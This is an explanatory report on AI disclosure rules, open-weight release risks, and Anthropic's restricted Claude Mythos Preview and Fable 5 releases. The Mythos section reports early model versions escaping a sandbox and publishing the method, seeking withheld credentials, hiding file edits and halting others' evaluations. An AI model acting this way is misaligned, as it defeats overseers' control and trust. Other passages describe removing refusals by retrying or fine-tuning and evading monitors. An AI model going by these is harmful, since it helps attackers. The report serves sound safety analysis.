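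Companies can still disclose more than the law requires. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so Google probably chose to include much of what is in Argon's 217 pages, though it may have needed some of the same material for the AI Office. A report's detail and the bad news it contains are therefore better evidence of candour than its publication date, which may be entirely due to the law.

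### Models used inside the company

California and the EU both require developers to report on models they use internally, but neither sets out exactly what the public should learn about them. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap in a 2026 paper. Their definition of internal deployment covers any model that does "privileged" work for its developer, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. Most earlier definitions covered only models reserved for the company's own staff. The broader definition makes sense because a model that corrupted its successor's training data would do the same damage whether or not the public could also use it.

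The paper contains 15 questions for developers. They include how much of the company's computing power goes to internal models, whether those models work for minutes or days without human direction, what staff are not allowed to use them for, and whether anyone has tried to fool the systems that monitor them.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think offer a large benefit at little cost:

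- which worrying behaviours the company looks for in its models, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how far the internal models exceed the public ones in areas such as hacking
- what protections the company has put around the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The last would probably be the most informative. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90% of such changes in one quarter and 30% a year later, outsiders would know that AI systems were now shaping their successors with much less supervision, without learning what the changes were.

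Disclosure also has risks. Details of computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and a rival that saw a big shift towards internal use might speed up its own work. A description of the monitoring could help attackers get round it, or help a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) do the same. A company that had to publish whatever it found might avoid looking closely at its own practices. And if one developer revealed poor controls, others could cite them to argue that their own were good enough.

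The proposed remedy is to publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators in confidence. For example, a company could tell the public that a second AI system monitors its coding agents, and tell only the regulator which kinds of misbehaviour that system tends to miss. This deals fairly well with concerns about trade secrets and security. It helps less with embarrassment, as Charnock and colleagues concede, because a regulator that reads about poor controls may object to them.

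Timing the reports is also difficult because an internal model has no launch day. Developers can keep training it and giving it new work, so the paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The company would have to judge what counts as significant, which gives it some room to delay bad news. Anthropic has already published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public. It also disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for safety tests before its staff could use the model widely.

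Outsiders would still have trouble checking any of this. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report leaves a record that others can later hold against them. But the record deters them only if someone eventually finds out what happened, which is least likely with a model used only inside the company. Giving outside evaluators direct access to the models is a better check. In May 2026 METR published a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given it access to their most capable internal models, the first to cover several companies.

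## Open weights: gpt-oss and Evo 2

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards or withdraw the model afterwards, so it has to find any serious danger before release. Google was late to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but if the missing tests had revealed one, it could still have restricted the model or withdrawn it.

The main safeguard that still comes with downloaded weights is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Users can often remove it with further training, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even easier way round it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI reports that when the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, testers got round the refusals by trying again a few times.

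The most dangerous thing a hostile user could turn an open model into therefore matters much more than how often the model refuses requests at release. A developer can investigate this before release by modifying the model as a hostile user would.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had planned the release for June 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, first postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). After the next postponement, BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted that he had never explained what that was.

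The safety delay came in July, a week before the planned launch. Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not retire the model later (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The model came out in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025). The delay of about three weeks was a small sacrifice, and OpenAI had not said which test results would end or prolong it.

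The published tests are better evidence of care than the delay. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses unsafe requests. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could retrain gpt-oss. They then retrained the larger version of gpt-oss as this attacker would, using the training system OpenAI uses for its own products, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

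The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in the areas of biology relevant to weapons, and gave it a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in competitions.

OpenAI compared the retrained models with three open rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model, o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the "High" threshold of its safety framework in both biology and hacking. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it would be below High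 as well.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin, and was well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average across these, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

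The training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the researchers gained nothing by removing its refusals. The model mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the hardest set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed in a live network probably could not.

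### What the tests could justify

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological help already available from open models, but would not advance the frontier. The evidence supports this fairly well, though better for hacking than for biology. OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the High threshold was not far off. Nobody tested how much the model helped novices. The researchers inferred the danger from question-and-answer tests, most of which used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and from OpenAI's own rating of o3.

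Some of the known errors bias the results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and gave the model simple tools, so a real attacker might get better performance from it. But they did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison than it was.

OpenAI also took feedback on the study from METR and others outside the company. This feedback is useful but falls short of replication, because the study relied on OpenAI's internal training system and the company did not release the retrained models. It had little choice, since releasing them would have given attackers models already trained for misuse. However, anyone with enough money can now retrain the public model and check whether OpenAI underestimated its risks, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

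The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as OpenAI's argument for the last step of GPT-2's release, because many small steps can add up to a dangerous increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. OpenAI used the High threshold to do this for gpt-oss. It had no such threshold in 2019, so gpt-oss is a clear improvement in method. But Wallace and colleagues also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and said that safe releases would then probably need new techniques.

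### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

One such technique is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous biology out of the training text and roughly halving the amount it used from several biology datasets. The reduction made no visible difference. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not cut the biology data in this way.

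The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, made a much sharper cut to the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. Evo 2 learned to predict the next chemical letter in a genetic sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. It was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), published in the journal *Nature*, describes the model. Biologists can use Evo 2 to estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, or to propose new sequences. Arc made the model fully open.

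Evo 2's developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, citing ethical and safety risks, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. This suits an open model well because it leaves much less dangerous knowledge for users to extract. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, so a user only has to get past the refusal.

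Arc's team checked that excluding certain kinds of virus had worked. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did badly on those viruses, and no better than chance at some tasks. When testers asked it to generate sequences for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion also weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, so scientists who study those viruses for good reasons have a worse tool. It's hard to think of a commercial motive for making a biology model worse at human disease, and anyone can download the model and confirm that its predictions are weaker. By the checks that apply to any act of restraint, the exclusion is stronger evidence of caution than OpenAI's three-week delay.

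Those measurements describe Evo 2 as Arc released it. Later research, including *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training can partly undo the exclusion, so the exclusion makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations before a release should account for what a model could gain from additional biological data. OpenAI applied the same principle to gpt-oss.

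Excluding training data probably works better for preventing biological misuse than for preventing hacking. A developer can identify the genomes of dangerous viruses and remove them from the training data without making the rest of the model much worse. It would be far harder to remove the ability to attack software from a model used for programming, because finding flaws to fix takes much the same knowledge as finding flaws to exploit.

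### Arguments for releasing the weights

People who warn about open models also depend on them. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to a model's weights. It also lists practical benefits. For example, a hospital could run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an AI company, and the company could not change or retire the version the hospital relied on.

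Another argument for open weights is that if a handful of companies hold all the best models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. One consultant quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* expects strong open models to spread innovation beyond those few companies. A count by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, gives some sign that this is already happening. Of the ten models that developers used most through the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026, eight had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

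But most people who have the weights of a large open model cannot run it, as Mozilla concedes in its report. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running it needs at least 64 specialised chips. Open release takes power away from the original developer, but much of that power goes to companies with large data centres.

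The strongest argument for open weights is that defenders need these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Defenders who depend on a closed model need its developer's permission, and its safeguards may mistake their work for an attack.

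A critic quoted in the same article thinks Delangue overstates this, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. An October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports the critic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

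The critic's reply is convincing about the most dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify keeping every model closed. Most of the benefits of openness come from models far below any dangerous threshold. Above such a threshold, a developer can give vetted defenders restricted access to a closed model, though this leaves out small organisations that nobody has vetted. A sensible policy would therefore be to publish weights below the threshold and withhold them above it, provided that the developer tests the worst case honestly.

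Such a policy binds only the developers who adopt it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web.

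### How much time withholding a model buys

The protection from one company keeping a dangerous model closed lasts only until someone else publishes the weights of a model about as capable. In 2026, several groups estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed models that the best open model could match and measuring the time between them. Epoch AI estimated the lag for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it for hacking. The newest estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

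| Estimate | Ability compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

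These figures depend on the method. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is statistically clearly better. If it required the open model to have the higher score, its estimate would rise from four months to six. The lag also grows each day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

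The true gap in general ability may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to public tests, and that companies with closed models sometimes withhold their best ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may not run them at full quality.

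In AISI's hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated company network, where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. If Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6 because of its hacking skills, anyone could still have downloaded a model with similar skills on the short tasks four months later. Withholding it might have slowed Z.ai a little, since developers can train their models on the output of better ones. Attackers would not have had to pay more to use GLM-5.2 instead, since AISI put the cost of a full-length run in its simulated networks at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.6.

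AISI calls this lag preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The lag is getting shorter; AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A developer can also waste much of that time by ending restricted access early. Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon to security teams for only 13 days, about a tenth of a four-month lag, although Argon's safeguards continued to offer some protection after the general release.

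The lag could be longer for an unusually large advance. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but trailed those models by a wide margin. Even so, a company that withholds a model because of its hacking ability would be unwise to count on a lead of more than about four months.

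## Claude Mythos Preview: a model offered only to defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable model.

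A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Earlier Claude models could find vulnerabilities but could rarely exploit them. Mythos Preview could do both, and could also combine several exploits into a complete attack, which worried Anthropic's testers most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

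### What the model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the model on real software. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy read the reports and filtered out trivial problems.

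The oldest flaw they found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. Mythos Preview found that a start number about two billion away from the real one would overflow the arithmetic, so OpenBSD would treat the number as both before the gap and after everything received so far. It would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted gap, and crash. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it remotely.

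The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The researchers spent almost $20,000 on about a thousand runs, which also produced several dozen other findings.

The clearest comparison with an earlier model was a test on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally contains a hijacked web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When the researchers removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

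Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, so a company that improves a programming assistant may also make it better at hacking.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours of expert work, to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later recorded 6 successes in 10 attempts.

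The model did not complete a second network, which simulated industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part rather than in the control systems. Neither network had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might get further.

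### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work on their own products and on open-source software.

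Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

The partners had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers would have. Anthropic used classifiers to detect misuse, such as building a computer worm, but did not use them to block requests, because defenders often need to write an exploit to test a fix. Safety therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse quickly.

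On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet security requirements before they could use the model.

Anthropic explained why it was withholding Mythos Preview and made the release of similar models conditional on safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses, but it gave no date. In June it said that it had not built such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. It later released Claude Fable, a public version of this class of model with added safeguards. The version without those safeguards is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos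 5.2*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restricted release, as the system card says in a footnote. That makes the decision better evidence of voluntary restraint, but it also means the company's best-known safety policy would not have stopped less careful managers from releasing the model.

### A system card for a model that was not on sale

Claude Mythos Preview's system card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. In the 244-page card, Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned so far (the closest to what its developers intended), but also as the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

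In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model escaped and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

Other early versions searched for passwords and similar credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. One edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the project's history. When a researcher asked another to stop one evaluation, it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. It saw no clear cover-ups by the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

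Anthropic had tried to catch such problems with its 24-hour review before wide internal use. Its staff ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and approved it. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when employees gave the model long tasks that the review had not simulated well. Anthropic published this failure itself, which is much better evidence of candour than the card's length, because outsiders would probably not have learned of it otherwise.

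The card also reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, that the model was considering whether it was being tested. This makes the card's reassuring results less certain, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Outsiders could check only some of these claims. The card names METR and Epoch AI as testers of the model's ability to do AI research but does not name the outside groups behind its hacking results. AISI's own publication partly made up for this. Anthropic concluded that human researchers, rather than earlier AI models, caused the jump in ability, but admitted that it could not publicly substantiate its most direct evidence. It gave external reviewers more detail.

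The claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities was hard to check because more than 99% of them were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes of some reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing about its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had exactly that document in April. Until then, as the researchers admit, the document could be empty.

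Security contractors hired by Anthropic provided its evidence of quality. They reviewed 198 of the model's reports of flaws and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This evidence is useful, but the sample is small and Anthropic was paying the reviewers.

### Why equal access could favour attackers

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier security tools did. When fuzzers (programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes) appeared, people worried that attackers would use them. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard defence. The researchers are more worried about the transition, when a powerful new tool can be used on decades of old software that nobody has checked with it.

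Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that giving everyone the model at once favours attackers, because repairing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. An attacker has to find the flaw and build the exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything, release it and wait for users to install it.

The paper models this as a game with three players. The AI company moves first and chooses how long defenders will have the new model before attackers get it. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three vulnerabilities. Each week, each of them picks one vulnerability and attempts the next step on it, with a chance of success that depends on which model they have. Once the attacker has an exploit, it can do damage every week, but the damage shrinks as users install the patch. The attacker can also wait for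 a patch and study its changes to find the flaw.

If a step has a probability *p* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. In the paper, someone with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding a flaw in a given week and a 26% chance of building an exploit for it. An attacker with the model therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. A defender also has to find the flaw, then has a 31% chance each week of writing a patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully. Releasing the patch takes one more week, so the defender needs about 10.2 weeks.

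| Who has which model | Average time until the attacker has an exploit | Average time until the defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides makes the defender three weeks faster but increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has the model, the patch comes first. This simplified calculation covers one vulnerability and omits the attacker's option of learning from the patch, which the full game includes.

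The company also has to consider what waiting costs. The paper defines its payoff as

*U* = *u* − *cW*

where *u* is the defender's welfare (less damage means higher welfare), *W* is the number of weeks the company withholds the model from attackers, and *c* is the cost of each week's delay. Landolt and colleagues solved the race for every possible *W* by working backwards from the final week, and chose the *W* with the highest payoff. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two vulnerabilities, the answer was 24 weeks, or about 168 days. This reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. Keeping the model from everyone did worse than the head start, because defenders then got no advantage either.

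### What the 80–95% figure means

Landolt and colleagues report that a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations. This does not mean that a real head start is that likely to be the right decision.

The researchers had no measurements of how likely someone with a given model is to find or patch a flaw in a week, so they asked GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from published test results and the models' system cards. For each of four model upgrades, they drew 150 random sets of probabilities around the panel's averages, with more spread where the simulated experts had disagreed more, and worked out the best release plan for each set. A head start was the best plan in 80% of the draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview.

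The percentages therefore show how often the conclusion holds despite disagreement within the panel. But all five experts were the same AI model, so they probably made some of the same mistakes, and the real uncertainty is likely greater.

The cost of delay is another weak point. The researchers had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the model recommends a limited head start. They report that a head start remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined, but its length changed. With one vulnerability instead of two, the recommended length also fell, from 24 weeks to 12.

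The game also leaves out much of what made the real decision difficult. It has a single defender, who gets the model immediately, while Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and left everyone else waiting. It does not allow for safeguards on a public release, or for another company releasing a similar model during the head start. It does, however, assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The paper makes a good case for giving defenders access first, but its 168 days should not be taken as a recommended waiting time.

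### Publicity and the choice of partners

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says Anthropic's caution may be justified, but sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in the announcement and compares the announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. It adds that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of the competition.

The evidence of danger was much stronger than in 2019. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. But he checked the OpenBSD fix in the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, who had seen AI-written bug reports change from obvious rubbish to real findings within about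 a month. Together with AISI's results, this makes it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing, although Anthropic surely benefited from the attention.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, but outsiders don't know how much those sales would have earned. The $100 million in credits cost the company less than $100 million in cash would have, assuming it charges more for the model than it spends running it.

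Another objection is that a private company decided whose software to protect first. Most of the launch partners were very large American companies, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access might also help them commercially. The best reply is that the partners' software is used almost everywhere, so a repair to Linux or a web browser also protects people outside Glasswing. The list included Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't simply favouring its friends.

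This is a better argument for the order in which organisations got access than for leaving the choice to Anthropic. The company wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for such work. In June, when it had admitted or was admitting about 200 organisations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, but Anthropic still runs the scheme.

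Widening access also gives intruders more accounts to steal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that unauthorised users might reach the model and cause serious failures, even by accident. Anthropic's classifiers monitored partners' requests but did not block them, so someone using a stolen account could have done damage before anyone at Anthropic reacted.

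### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

Anthropic reported in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that by 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. The company said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and repair flaws.

Repairs to open-source software had fallen far behind. Anthropic's scan had produced 6,202 findings rated high or critical. Reviewers had by then confirmed 1,726 findings as real and 1,094 of those as high or critical, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 projects to developers and knew of 97 repairs, or about 6%, according to company figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability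 disclosure dashboard* (2026).

That percentage makes the programme look slightly worse than it was. Developers had been working on some of the flaws for only a few weeks, and Anthropic's policy gives them at least 90 days before it publishes details. They also dealt with the serious flaws faster. According to an article reposted on longform.social, they had repaired 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them, or about 14%. But the article adds that some maintainers of open-source projects had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

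Organisations with more staff could move much faster. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. That was roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. So a head start most helped organisations that already had engineers available to use it.

Similarly, in the simulations in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the speed of writing and testing patches affected the damage more than the speed of finding flaws. Anthropic's original package, with $100 million in credits and only $4 million in donations, probably favoured finding flaws too heavily, although partners could also use the credits to write patches. In June the company said it would gradually move its support towards reporting and repairing flaws.

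Defenders had little time before rivals built similar models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was already close behind, since its GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in AISI's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later scored 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic notes that each company used its own tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

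Defenders keep their head start when a rival closed model appears, as long as its developer also restricts dangerous uses. A comparable open-weight model would end that head start, but even Kimi K3, which has open weights, still trailed the best closed models at hacking. Defenders therefore had longer to prepare for unrestricted models than OpenAI's progress suggests, but many of the flaws they needed to fix were still unpatched in late May.

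## Claude Fable 5: public release, government suspension and return

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

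In its launch post, Anthropic called its new safeguards robust enough for general release, although it had said earlier in June that it did not yet have such safeguards. It may have been waiting for final test results, but outsiders could not tell what had changed so quickly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

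### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers check prompts and responses for content about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. If a classifier detects one of these, an older, weaker model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards so that the defenders in Project Glasswing could use the model's full ability.

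An answer from a weaker model is more useful to a legitimate user than a refusal, and it gives an attacker little that Opus 4.8 could not already provide. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits.

Fable 5 still has dangerous abilities, which users can reach if they get past its classifiers. Anthropic therefore invited outsiders to attack the safeguards before launch. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this at launch, but it released the model anyway.

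Anthropic argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that its staff could detect them before attackers used them widely. To help detect them, it began keeping customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to store.

### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only harmless material instead of something dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch, so more legitimate users got answers from Opus 4.8.

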